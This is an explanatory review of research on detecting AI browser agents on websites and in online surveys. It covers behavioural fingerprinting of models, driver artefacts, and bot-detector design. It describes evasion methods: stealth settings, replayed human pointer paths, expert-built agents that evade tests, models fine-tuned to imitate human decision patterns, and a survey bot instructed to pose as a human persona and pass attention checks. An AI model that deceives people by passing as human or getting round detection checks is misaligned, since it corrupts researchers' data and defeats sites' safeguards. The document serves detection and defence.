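FP-Agent identifies products, each combining an AI model with the software that controls the browser. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) asked whether a website could recognise the model itself. They see this mainly as a danger to the agent's user, because a malicious site that recognised the model could serve hidden instructions that work especially well against it.

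The researchers ran 14 models with the same agent software, Midscene.js, which shows the model only screenshots. The models answered questions on Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon, with 1,050 tasks for each model. A script recorded their actions, and the researchers summarised each session in 41 features, such as the time between clicks, how far down the page the agent scrolled and where it clicked. The study included no human visitors, because the researchers assumed the site had already identified the visitor as an agent.

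The classifier's macro-F1 was between 0.73 and 0.79 on the four sets of tasks, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. The paper's headline figure of "up to 96%" is the score for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of tasks. The lowest score for any model was 45%. A model's skill at the tasks was almost unrelated to how easily the classifier recognised it.

Timing was the most useful evidence. The classifier's scores fell sharply when the researchers added random delays between actions, but largely recovered after they trained it on sessions with delays. The retrained classifier relied more on what the models did, such as where they clicked and how often they followed links.

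The classifier failed when the agent software changed. The researchers also ran six of the models with a second agent program, Browser Use. The classifier scored about 0.80 to 0.83 when it was trained and tested on the same software, but only 0.10 to 0.21 when it was trained on one program and tested on the other. Guessing would give 0.17. Training on both programs brought the score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. The site also mattered. A classifier for all 14 models scored 0.30 on Amazon after training on Wikipedia, and 0.26 on Wikipedia after training on Amazon.

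A site owner who wants to recognise agents by their behaviour would therefore need fresh examples for each new combination of model and software, preferably from that site. Retraining takes only seconds, but the researchers needed about three days and $2,890 in model fees to collect their examples.

They also tested whether the classifier could detect an unfamiliar model by leaving one model at a time out of its training data. For most models, the AUC (here the chance that a session from the new model looks less familiar than one from a known model) was above 0.60, which is only slightly better than guessing. For Seed-2.0-Lite, it was below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks, although that model was among the easiest to recognise when included in training. Its sessions were apparently easy to mistake for another model's. FP-Agent might have a similar problem with new agents.

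### Adding network evidence

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, combined behaviour with evidence that a site receives before the visitor does anything on the page. They ran AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern, and agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 30 times each, and compared these six agents with 30 people and 30 runs of each of three traditional crawlers. The visitors went through seven short pages, which included a button that appeared only when the pointer was over a panel and a quiz whose hidden labels contradicted the visible answers.

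The researchers held out one run of every agent and trained on the rest, repeating this 30 times so that each run was in the test set once.

| Evidence | Features | Accuracy | F1 for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 9 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Set-up of the encrypted connection | 29 | 74.7% | 0.69 |
| Headers sent with each request | 35 | 82.0% | 0.95 |
| Behaviour on the page | 108 | 87.6% | 0.98 |
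| All four | 181 | 97.1% | 1.00 |

The last two rows leave out the crawlers, which did not run the script that records behaviour.

The perfect score for timing is suspicious. Kang and colleagues say they calculated one timing measure, the variability of the request rate, after pooling all of an agent's runs. If they gave that number to the classifier, it was the same for every run of an agent, so the classifier could have identified the agent from it alone. The same problem would affect the combined test, so its 97.1% score may also be too high. The researchers also warn that timing may not carry over to other tasks or newer agents.

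The network scores for people may only show that the classifier learned to recognise one laptop. To protect participants' privacy, the researchers had all 30 people use a laptop the researchers owned, so their connections and headers were much the same.

The behavioural result for people is more convincing, and in one respect better than FP-Agent's, because each person took part only once and so was never in both the training and the test data. The F1 of 0.984 corresponds to recognising all 30 people and mistaking one agent run for a person. But 30 people are too few to rule out that around 10% of people would be mistaken for agents. Some of the accuracy may also come from how this test was set up, because one feature was which pages the visitor had opened. The Anthropic, Google and Skyvern agents always skipped the last page, while the people were told to complete all seven.

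Network evidence and behaviour complemented each other. The Anthropic and Google agents were almost indistinguishable by their connections and headers. For the Google agent, F1 was 0.00 with connection features and 0.11 with headers, but 0.97 with behaviour. Kang and colleagues suggest that the two agents share a back-end system. A simpler explanation is that both companies' tools let developers supply the browser, and the researchers may have used the same one for both. Network evidence was more useful for identifying Browser Use. Its behaviour was relatively hard to identify, with an F1 of 0.72, but all its requests had combinations of headers that a real browser would not send.

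Connection details and headers are also available from the first requests, while behavioural evidence takes time to accumulate. After three requests, the combined classifier already had a macro-F1 of just over 0.6, which might be enough to justify an extra check but not to block a visitor.

The two studies disagree about Skyvern's pointer. Wang and colleagues saw it jump from click to click, like every other agent's. Kang and colleagues recorded far more pointer movement from Skyvern than from any other agent, and described its behaviour as human-like. Kang and colleagues' pages may have required more movement, or they may have used a newer version of Skyvern than Wang and colleagues did. If the newer version explains the difference, a software update weakened one of FP-Agent's clearest signals within months.

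## Detectors that know only "human" and "bot"

FP-Agent had a class for every agent in its test, but many bot detectors have only two classes, human and bot. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) built four such detectors for *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* and tested them on agent sessions. Three of the four mistook between 30% and 39% of these sessions for human ones. Adding a third class, "agent", eliminated this error. However, the detectors mainly recognised the software that controlled the browser, and the perfect scores may partly reflect how the researchers assembled their data.

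### The data and the four detectors

The researchers took more than 14,000 human sessions from Capycap's *CaptchaSolve30k*, a public collection of recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs designed as short games. They also recorded 1,025 agent sessions, in which Anthropic's Claude did ten tasks in Chrome, such as filling in a form, logging in and following links on Wikipedia. Claude controlled Chrome through Playwright, a driver (a program that passes commands to a browser).

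Real bot traffic with reliable labels is hard to obtain, so the researchers simulated the 5,000 bots, generating each session as a row of numbers drawn from bell curves. About a third of the sessions had no mouse, scroll or keyboard activity, another third had the fast, straight movements of a simple script, and the rest overlapped with human behaviour.

The researchers described each session with 17 measurements, such as pointer movements per second, and seven yes/no flags, such as whether it contained any keyboard activity. They trained four standard kinds of classifier on 5,000 human and simulated bot sessions, then ran them on the agent sessions.

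| Classifier | Agent sessions it called human | Average probability it gave to "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network | 39.1% | 0.63 |
| SAINT, a neural network designed for tables of data | 34.5% | 0.63 |
| Random forest, which averages many decision trees | 30.0% | 0.55 |
| XGBoost, the method behind FP-Agent | 0.0% | 0.90 |

None of these is a commercial detector, so the figures don't show how many agents get past the products that websites buy.

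### Why a missing class causes errors

A two-class detector can only report which of its two groups a visitor resembles more, even if the visitor resembles neither.

```
Two classes
  people          →  "human"
  simulated bots  →  "bot"
  AI agents       →  "human" or "bot", whichever they resemble more

Three classes
  people          →  "human"
  simulated bots  →  "bot"
  AI agents       →  "agent"
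```

If people and bots are equally common, the ideal two-class detector would give a session with measurements x this probability of being human:

P(human | x) = p(x | human) / (p(x | human) + p(x | bot))

Suppose an agent behaves in a way that occurs in one human session in 10,000 and one bot session in 20,000. The formula gives a 67% chance that the visitor is human, although hardly any people behave like this. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering the probability of "bot" raises the probability of "human". If the detector also had a class for agents, with all three classes equally likely beforehand, and half of all agent sessions looked like this, the probability of "agent" would be 99.97%.

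The researchers retrained three kinds of classifier with the extra class, using 1,025 sessions of each type and ten random splits of the data. In all 30 runs, the classifiers identified every agent in the test set and never mistook a person or a bot for an agent.

The study attributes the original error to the lack of a separate class for agents, but a lack of agents in the training data would explain it equally well. The researchers accept in a footnote that a two-class detector would call agents bots if it were trained on agents labelled as bots. A third class is still useful because it lets a shop admit shopping agents while blocking scrapers.

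It also doesn't help with the next unfamiliar kind of visitor. A detector could instead label such visitors "unfamiliar", but Lugoloobi and colleagues had only limited success at detecting AI models that weren't in their training data.

XGBoost caught every agent even without a third class for agents, which Choudhary and colleagues call a coincidence. The model relied on the absence of scroll events and of pointer movement before clicks. It had probably learned to label missing activity as "bot" because a third of the simulated bots were inactive, and the agents happened to match that pattern.

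The other classifiers' errors also depended on the simulated bots, because the classifiers were trained to distinguish people from those bots. The researchers describe the 39.1% figure as independent of the simulation because the people and agents were real. One measurement the classifiers used was the share of clicks that came just after a sudden leap of the pointer. It averaged about 0.05 for people, 0.55 for the simple simulated scripts and 0 for agents. The agents' pointers probably moved too rarely for any movement to count as a leap. On this measurement, agents looked more like people than like bots. With different simulated bots, the error could have been much larger or smaller.

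### A trace of the driver

The researchers expected to be able to identify agents by the timing of their actions. An agent waits while its model processes the page, then carries out several actions quickly, then waits again. Four of the measurements captured this rhythm, for example by comparing short and long gaps between actions.

None of the four turned out to be necessary. The researchers removed measurements one at a time, each time choosing the one whose loss did least harm. They had removed all four by the tenth step, and the detector still caught every agent. Two measurements were left at the end:

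- pointer events per second: r = N / T, where N is the number of pointer movements the browser reported and T is the length of the session
- variation in click length: the standard deviation of t_up − t_down, where t_down is when the mouse button went down and t_up is when it came up

A physical mouse sends a stream of positions as it moves, and people hold the button down for about 110 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of about 30. By default, the Playwright driver moves the pointer in one step and releases the button with no delay, according to the *Mouse* page of its documentation. The agent sessions therefore had few pointer events and almost no variation in click length. The driver would leave these automation artefacts whether Claude or a ten-line script gave the commands.

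The detector could work without the agent's own rhythm, but that rhythm may still have been detectable. Timing was the most useful evidence for Lugoloobi and colleagues, whose main tests ran every model through the same driver.

The detector needed both measurements to catch agents reliably. With pointer events alone, it caught only 70% of ordinary agent sessions, since some people also produced few events. With both, it caught them all and mistook no person or bot for an agent. It was worse at separating people from the simulated bots, and needed five measurements to bring its macro-F1 for all three classes above 0.99. The researchers also say they included the seven yes/no flags in every combination they tried, so the detector used more than two features. One of the flags was navigator.webdriver, which by itself exposes many automated browsers.

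The search also showed why recall is misleading on its own. A detector that used only the straightness of the pointer's path labelled every visitor an agent. This gave it 100% recall but only 33% precision, because a third of the test sessions were agents.

The signal did not depend on any single measurement. When the researchers dropped the measurement of pointer leaps, the detector still caught every agent. But the measurements share a cause, so they are not independent evidence. An agent that hides one artefact still shows the others, but a different driver could remove them all at once.

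### Replaying human pointer paths

The researchers then disguised the agents' behaviour in four increasingly realistic ways. The simplest added curved paths and random delays, and the most realistic replayed pointer paths that Capycap had recorded from people, with human-like timing. The three-class detector caught all 1,274 disguised sessions, including the 524 with replayed paths.

Their explanation is that the disguise changed the path but not how the driver delivered the action. The final click still arrived without the pointer movement that normally leads up to it, and the page still scrolled without signals from a mouse wheel. A detector that checks for these gaps doesn't need to analyse the shape of the path.

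This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The replayed sessions also had human-like click lengths, which should have weakened one of the two key measurements, yet the two together still caught every session. Playwright's documentation describes a command that sends mouse-wheel signals, so the events were missing because of how this agent scrolled, not because of a fixed property of Playwright.

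The detector made no errors in 524 sessions, so its true miss rate for this kind of replay is probably below about 0.6%. The study's headline count of 22,990 correct predictions is less informative because it counts each session ten times, once for each retrained version, and includes ordinary agent sessions, most of which the detector had seen in training.

### What else could explain the perfect scores

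The people and the agents had no tasks in common. The people played Capycap's games, which involve herding sheep, threading a needle and stacking shapes, and usually last 8 to 15 seconds. Players use the pointer almost constantly and never type or scroll. The agents filled in forms and read articles.

To check whether the detector was just recognising the task, the researchers removed the measurements most closely tied to it, such as typing speed and scrolling. The detector still identified every agent. But they kept pointer events per second, which also depends heavily on the task. Someone guiding sheep into a pen moves the mouse throughout, while someone reading Wikipedia may not touch it for a minute. Click length also depends on the task, because people hold the button down longer when dragging a shape than when clicking a link.

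The two groups' recordings also came from different systems. Capycap's software sampled the pointer's position 240 times a second on a 200-by-200 grid, and some players used touchscreens. The agents' recorder logged events as the browser reported them, with positions in screen pixels. The number of pointer events per second therefore depends partly on how the researchers converted Capycap's samples into events. Unless they rescaled the grid, a 100-unit jump covered half the width of a game but only a small part of a web page.

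This could also explain why replay failed to evade the detector. The replayed paths came from people, but the researchers recorded the new sessions in the browser, as they had the other agent sessions. The detector may have been partly detecting the recording system. The best check would be to use the agents' recorder to record people doing the same ten tasks.

The artefact is probably real, because jumping pointers also appeared in FP-Agent's test, where people and agents did the same tasks on the same pages. But the Munich study can't show how often a detector based on these signals would misclassify people as bots on an ordinary website. It also can't show how well the detector would work on other agents, because every agent session used the same model and driver.

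### Signals that last as long as the driver

Choudhary and colleagues justify their focus on Playwright by naming three agent programs built on it: Browser Use, Stagehand and Skyvern. But Browser Use had already abandoned Playwright. Its *We switched from Playwright to CDP* (2025) announced the change that August, almost a year before the study came out. CDP is the Chrome DevTools Protocol, which lets other programs inspect and control Chrome.

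The company wanted more speed and control. Sweeting explains in *Closer to the Metal* that Playwright passes every command through a relay program on its way to the browser, which adds a noticeable delay when an agent makes thousands of small checks. Browserbase's *Why we're graduating from Playwright* gives similar reasons for moving Stagehand off Playwright.

The artefacts may survive such a change. Playwright controls Chrome through CDP, so the researchers expect other drivers that use the protocol to leave similar traces, though they acknowledge that nobody has tested this. FP-Agent's test offers some support, since the jumps appeared in all seven products. However, developers can choose how often their agent moves the pointer or how long it holds the button, and an agent that operates the whole computer can send its input through the operating system instead of CDP.

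Browser makers can also remove an artefact unintentionally. Castle's *Why a classic CDP bot detection signal suddenly stopped working* describes a popular check for programs that control Chrome through CDP. The check worked even on bots that hid navigator.webdriver and misreported their browser, but it stopped working in May 2025 after changes to how Chrome's JavaScript engine displays objects to developers. According to Chrome's developer documentation, headless Chrome used to be a separate program that shared none of the main browser's code, but the two now share it. Any check that relied on differences between them may no longer work.

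These failures are easy to miss because when an artefact disappears, the detector keeps running and reports fewer bots, just as it would if fewer bots were visiting. To tell the difference, a site owner has to keep testing the detector on known agents. If its recall drops, it needs retraining.

### Undisguised agents and determined impostors

Many agents don't try to hide. A company that sells a shopping assistant wants it to finish the purchase, and has little reason to add human-like tremor to its pointer movements. A detector that recognises such agents is useful to a site that wants to measure agent traffic or send assistants to a simpler checkout page. Its success with them is much less informative about whether it can catch an agent built to pass as human, because that agent's operator can test it against detectors and fix whatever gives it away.

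Disguising an agent often fails when the disguise covers only part of the evidence. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six agents to test sites and examined their addresses, encrypted connections and browser fingerprints. A classifier that used all three distinguished between the agents, older automation tools and people with 99.3% accuracy, although the human data came only from the researchers' own machines.

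"Stealth" settings often made agents easier to detect. Crawl4AI's stealth setting replaced the browser's version number with an older one, which contradicted other information the browser gave. Browser Use's stealth mode connected from data-centre addresses with poor reputations, possibly because of a configuration mistake. Two agents, Claude for Chrome and OpenClaw, still got past every defence on the test sites, including CAPTCHAs and Cloudflare's free tools, although the researchers could distinguish them from people.

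In a stress test reported in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026), existing detectors accepted an agent that was more thoroughly disguised as human, although differences in the timing between its actions remained.

A single recall figure can hide how much worse a detector does on impostors than on undisguised agents. Suppose 10,000 agents visit a site and 200 of them are impostors. A detector that catches 99% of the undisguised agents and 10% of the impostors catches 9,722 agents, so its recall is 97%. But it misses 180 of the 200 impostors, the agents most likely to be there for fraud.

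A detector may also change the mix of agents that visit a site. If the site blocks every agent it recognises, customers who want to use an agent have a reason to switch to a disguised one, which would make their agents harder to tell from those of thieves.

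## Attention checks and cognitive tasks in online studies

Many researchers recruit for online surveys through platforms such as Prolific or Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), where people answer surveys for small fees. Every false respondent who goes undetected collects a fee. The researcher usually sees little more than an account number and what the respondent does on the page, whereas an online shop can check a visitor's browser, network address and payment card before deciding whether to trust them.

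AI agents can now give answers that pass nearly all the usual survey checks, but most still enter those answers in ways that people don't. In short psychological tests, they often get the same scores as people through a different process.

### What the checks were designed to catch

An attention check is a survey item that anyone who reads it should get right, such as an instruction to select "disagree" on the third line. A trap question lets respondents claim something that can't be true, such as having visited the moon. In an open-text check, respondents give a reason or an opinion in their own words.

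Researchers designed attention checks to catch careless people and simple bots, and passing them used to be strong evidence that a respondent wasn't a simple bot. If people pass each check 99% of the time and a bot guesses among five options, a person passes three checks 97% of the time and the bot 0.8%, a likelihood ratio of about 120. A language model can read and answer the questions, so it passes about as often as a person does and the ratio falls to about 1.

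According to *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, the best practice until recently was an open-text check that asked people to justify an answer in writing, because researchers expected to spot a bot's prose easily. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, says all these checks rely on the belief that careful, coherent answers are good data, but language models also give such answers.

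### An AI respondent that passed

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that completes surveys without human help. Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built it in two layers. One reads the page and enters the answers, with human-like reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. The other is a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which generates the answers. The program answers each survey as a random persona with an age, education, income, home state and political party, and it stores its earlier answers so that later ones are consistent with them.

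Westwood gave the program 20 attention checks from published research, 300 times each, with a new persona every time. It passed all but 10 of the 6,000 trials (99.8%). It never answered that it had visited the moon or lived in the invented town of Roscoville, Alabama. Westwood also tested it with "reverse shibboleths", tasks that are easy for language models but that most people can't do, such as writing FORTRAN code or quoting the Constitution exactly. It declined 97.7% of these, as most people would. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, it always typed 17.

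The program posed as a person because Westwood had instructed it to answer like one. Agents without such instructions often identify themselves as AI and refuse to answer questions meant for people, as Xu and Malkin (2026) found in *A Penny for Your Prompts* when they tested agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity on a survey.

The program did not imitate human respondents perfectly. It named 75% of US state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical respondent, and it never agreed with two particular statements on a scale that measures people's desire for chaos.

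A more important limit is that the 99.8% covers only the program's answers. To save time, Westwood generated them without running the layer that imitates typing and mouse movement. The result shows that a researcher can't rely on the answers to identify a person, but not whether the program would pass a check on how it entered them.

### What a few false answers could do

Westwood estimates that using the program to complete a typical survey costs about $0.05 in model fees. If the survey pays $1.50, nearly 97% of that payment is profit.

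Someone who wants to change a poll's result may not need many false answers. If the trailing candidate is behind by a share m of a poll with n respondents, an attacker who adds k false answers for that candidate reverses the lead once

k > m × n

Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents, and found that 10 to 52 false answers would have changed who was ahead. In a poll of 1,599 people, a one-point lead is about 16 people, so 17 false answers for the trailing candidate would reverse it. At $0.05 each, 52 answers cost $2.60. Pushing the new leader's advantage outside the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97 false answers.

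These numbers mostly reflect how close the polls were, since 17 paid humans could have the same effect. AI lowers the cost of the answers, but the attacker also needs accounts that the polling company accepts and then happens to select. Westwood acknowledges this, and thinks polls that draw their samples from lists of addresses or phone numbers are probably immune.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) mainly object that passing one survey, when someone supplies the link, does not show that an agent can survive for months on a managed platform, which tracks each account's history, device and pattern of answers. The objection is sound, though one author works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Their claim that Westwood withheld the code is less fair. Westwood published the code that generates and analyses the answers, and held back only the scripts that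 submit them to a live survey.

False respondents could also distort experiments. Westwood repeated a well-known study of whether Americans would support a military strike on another country. When the target was a democracy, support was about 9 percentage points lower among people in an earlier replication and about 34 points lower among the program's personas. The program usually guessed the study's hypothesis when asked, and Westwood concludes that it adjusted its answers to fit. It may also have exaggerated the difference because its training data associates democracies with peace. Either way, a researcher would see a larger effect than really exists, whereas a bot that answers at random makes effects look smaller.

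### Help, delegation and suspicion

Full automation is only one way for AI to get into survey data. In August 2025 a group based mainly in Berlin introduced the term "LLM pollution" for the wider problem (an LLM is a large language model). Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, distinguish three forms:

- partial mediation, in which a person takes the survey but gets help from a model, for example with translation, wording or ideas
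- full delegation, in which an agent completes the whole study
- spillover, in which people behave differently because they expect AI to be involved, even if it isn't

Suspicion of AI can change how participants behave even when no AI is present, so looking for AI can't detect this spillover. In a trust game, for example, a participant who suspects that the other player is a program may share less money, and the researcher will then underestimate how much they trust other people. Stricter bot checks could make this worse by reminding participants that bots might be present.

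The group's experience shows how hard the first two forms are to count. In a pilot study on Prolific, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. The 2025 paper describes "evidently LLM-mediated responses" in up to 45% of submissions. The published version, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026), more cautiously treats the copying and pasting as a sign of possible AI use. That caution seems right, since Xu and Malkin, who found at least one copy or paste in 31% of the responses to their survey, note that a single one doesn't necessarily indicate AI use.

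For the main study, Rilla and colleagues blocked pasting and added more checks. About 2.7% of participants had a suspicious score from Google's invisible reCAPTCHA v3, and 1.6%, or 16 people, used the word "hazelnut", which appeared only in white text that people couldn't see. Two of those 16 had a suspicious reCAPTCHA score, so either check alone would have missed most of those the other flagged. Several participants who passed every check still gave identical nonsensical answers.

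### How common it is on real platforms

The best measurement so far of AI agents in online surveys is *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers put 12 tests into one survey. Before using it online, they gave it to several AI agents, and to 211 people in person to find out how often each test wrongly flags a human.

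Five tests worked well. The best one flagged answers typed too fast, too regularly or with too few keystrokes, or pasted in a way that didn't look human. None of the 211 people failed it, while ChatGPT Atlas, Comet and Manus failed it every time, even when given basic instructions on avoiding detection. The other four tests were a multi-part reverse shibboleth, two hidden instructions that only a program would read, and reCAPTCHA v3.

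Some of the remaining tests could not distinguish people from agents because both passed more than 95% of the time, making the likelihood ratio for passing about 1. People failed the other tests more than 16% of the time. A researcher without the in-person group might have attributed those failures to bots.

On the seven platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one of the five good tests ranged from 6.0% on Prolific to 41.0% on MTurk, with the other five between 9% and 20%. In person it was 2.4%. If the tests catch every agent, the share of agents is:

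(failure rate − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate)

This gives about 4% for Prolific and 40% for MTurk. Both are probably too high, because people at home can do things that supervised people can't, such as pasting in a chatbot's answer. The difference between Prolific and the in-person group was also small enough to be due to chance.

The true figure would be higher if some agents evaded the tests. To check for this, the researchers asked independent experts to build agents that would evade detection. Six agents whose designers knew nothing about the survey failed every time. The commercial agents also failed every time when they ran on their own with an improved version of Westwood's instructions. Atlas passed a third of the time when a person helped it.

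One more agent, whose designer knew all the tests and could practise on the survey, was never caught, though it didn't attempt reCAPTCHA. The likelihood ratio for passing the other four tests was about 1 against this agent. But it took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run for a fee of $1.

Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, argue that cost is therefore the main protection, but a weak one because AI agents keep getting cheaper to run. At $6.23 per answer, the agent's cost would have to fall by 84% to match a $1 fee. But someone trying to change a poll doesn't need to make a profit, and Westwood's 52 false answers would cost only $324. Tchernichovski and Jacoby also point out that makers of agents can learn what to fix from each published set of tests. They suggest cameras and eye tracking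 as a stronger check, but these would deter people with reason to avoid identification, such as undocumented workers.

Partial help is a separate question. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) observed it directly in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly to their 712,930 survey submissions. ChatGPT had helped with 1.0% of the submissions, and the share had not risen in more than three years. 68% of the workers had used it for at least one submission, which is compatible with the low overall share because the average worker had made about 1,700 submissions. 21 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

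Asking people about AI use produces much lower figures. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, about 63% used ChatGPT weekly, but only 11% of those asked directly said they had ever used AI to help with a study. If other weekly users resemble the 408, the true share is at least 43% (0.63 × 0.68). Workers had little to fear from admitting it, since researchers paid for 99.6% of the submissions that ChatGPT had helped with, including all 60 where the instructions clearly prohibited AI.

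The 1.0% could be too low, since most of the workers also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the group used ChatGPT regularly.

Xu and Malkin compared Prolific with MTurk in the summer of 2025. They suspected AI help if a respondent copied questions out and pasted long answers in, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. By this standard, they suspected 8% of respondents on Prolific and 84% on MTurk. When asked who they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users chose a scientist or technologist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci. Only one other respondent out of 153 did. This pattern is strong evidence of AI use for now, but it depends on how particular models answer and could disappear with the next release.

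Disabling copy and paste on MTurk reduced signs of AI use but didn't produce good data. Nearly 30% of respondents then gave irrelevant answers or just wrote "yes" or "no".

| Measurement | What it counted | Prolific | MTurk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Suspicious pasting, or admitting AI use | 8% | 84% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failing any of five tests for agents | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | ChatGPT help visible in the worker's history | 1.0% | – |

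A study that Prolific paid for produced lower figures. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's own detector flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. Outsiders can't test the detector, as Westwood objected. The flagged MTurk responses were poor, whereas real chatbots did better than people on the same survey, so Gordon, the lead author, concludes that the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots. Such scripts may also account for many of the MTurk failures in the October study.

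The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* quotes a researcher, Litman, who found that many apparent bots were people abroad with poor English who wanted the fee. Amazon stopped accepting new MTurk customers at the end of July 2026.

### The same score by a different process

Typing is a simple kind of process evidence, and better software could make an AI agent's typing look human. Psychologists have long measured a deeper kind, the order and pattern of a person's decisions. *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these patterns could identify AI.

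The researchers chose 30 short tasks, mostly classics of cognitive psychology, that test memory, perception, planning and decision-making. Each has at most ten rounds and takes under a minute. They used results from 97 people on Prolific and from 50 runs each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models saw screenshots and replied with actions, which the Playwright driver carried out. For every task, the researchers recorded a score and several process features, then trained one classifier on the scores and another on the features.

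On 13 of the 30 tasks the agents' scores did not differ significantly from people's.

| Tasks | AUC from scores | AUC from process features |
|---|---|---|
| 13 with similar scores | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 17 with different scores | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The 0.55 is low partly because the researchers chose these 13 tasks for having similar scores, so a classifier that uses only scores was bound to do little better than guessing. Over all 30 tasks, scores alone gave an AUC of 0.77 and process features about 0.87, a smaller but still substantial advantage. More importantly, process features worked just as well on the tasks where scores were little help.

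One task was a CAPTCHA in which the visitor clicks every tile that shows a certain object. People and agents did equally well, but they differed in the order they clicked the tiles and how often they switched rows or columns.

The Iowa Gambling Task shows more fully what a process feature is. The player draws from four decks of cards, A to D, ten times. Each card wins or loses money, and decks C and D are the less risky ones. Here are two invented players:

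```
Player 1:  A B C C D D D C C D
Player 2:  A B C D C D C D C D
```

Both draw once from A, once from B and four times each from C and D. If every card in a deck paid the same, they would finish with the same money. Both also improve equally, from three good choices in the first five draws to five in the last five. But Player 1 stays with the same deck on four of the nine occasions when it could, and Player 2 never does. Psychologists call this feature stickiness:

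stickiness = draws that repeat the previous deck / draws after the first

Player 1 has a stickiness of 0.44 and Player 2 has 0. Other features record how often a player stays after a win or switches after a loss. None of these features depends on mouse movement, so they would remain if the driver changed, unlike the automation artefacts that revealed the agents in earlier tests.

The three models did not all differ from people in the same way. The table shows each model's average distance from people on three tasks, in standard deviations, so 0 would mean no difference. In the information sampling task, the player turns over numbered tiles before deciding which of two rows has the higher values. In the card sorting task, the player must work out a hidden rule that changes without warning. Centaur is a model trained on more than 10 million choices that people made in over 160 psychology experiments.

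| Model | Information sampling | Iowa Gambling Task | Card sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.15 | 3.32 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.26 | 0.56 | 1.38 |
| Centaur | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

Each of the three commercial models was fairly close to people on one task and far from them on the other two. A site that used only one task would therefore miss some models, even if that task detected others very well.

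### How far to trust the result

A single task would not make a good detector. If the classifier's scores for people and agents follow bell curves of equal width, then with an AUC of 0.88, a site that caught 90% of agents would also flag about 35% of people. If it flagged only 1% of people, it would catch about a quarter of agents.

Using several tasks should help, but perhaps less than it would if the tasks were independent. Five independent tasks of this strength could catch 90% of agents while flagging fewer than 1% of people. Three independent tasks with an AUC of 0.88 each should reach about 0.98 together, but Rmus and colleagues got only 0.89 when they combined the three tasks in the table above. The comparison is rough because that test included a different mix of models.

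Some of the difference between people and agents may also come from their instructions. In the information sampling task, the researchers told people that they would lose points for each tile they turned over and should keep that loss low. The agents' written instructions didn't mention losing points, although the number of tiles turned over was one of the process features. In a task about choosing between money now and more money later, the researchers told people there were no right or wrong answers, but told agents to reason about the trade-off. They didn't ask the model to act like a person in any of the published agent instructions.

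Three of the study's four authors work for Proof of Human, which sells human verification. The same three write in *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents* that models are not becoming more human-like as they become more capable. The 30-task study can't confirm this, because its commercial models all came out in 2025 and it did not compare older models with newer ones.

Earlier evidence from reaction times is weaker. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) examined 39 Prolific participants who pressed keys in response to targets on a screen. People's reaction times usually include some very slow ones, vary more when the average is slower, and are similar from one response to the next. Several participants' times lacked one or more of these patterns. The researchers suspect bots but could not check, and among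 39 people a few will look unusual by chance.

### Models trained to behave like people

An obvious way to try to evade a detector that relies on human decision patterns is to train a model to imitate them. Rmus and colleagues tested this by training five open models, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, to behave more like people on the three tasks. Some versions learned to copy people's individual choices, and others also learned to match people's averages on the process features. The table shows how often a classifier accepted each kind of model as human.

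| Model | Same task, same features | Same task, other features | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0–8% | – | – |
| Centaur | 44% | 43% | – |
| Trained on people's choices | 42% | 34% | 17% |
| Trained on process features as well | 66% | 39% | 20% |

On a task the models had been trained on, the largest passed as human 90.5% of the time, and even the smallest passed 74% of the time. The largest may pass more often than real people do. If a classifier's scores follow bell curves, an AUC of 0.89 means it accepts only about 81% of real people when it rejects people and accepts models as human at the same rate.

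Before any training, the same five models passed about 11% of the time. Training on process features raised that by 55 percentage points on the task they practised, but by only about 9 on a different one. The models had learned the statistics of a particular game, such as how often people stay with a deck, and these don't carry over to a card-sorting task.

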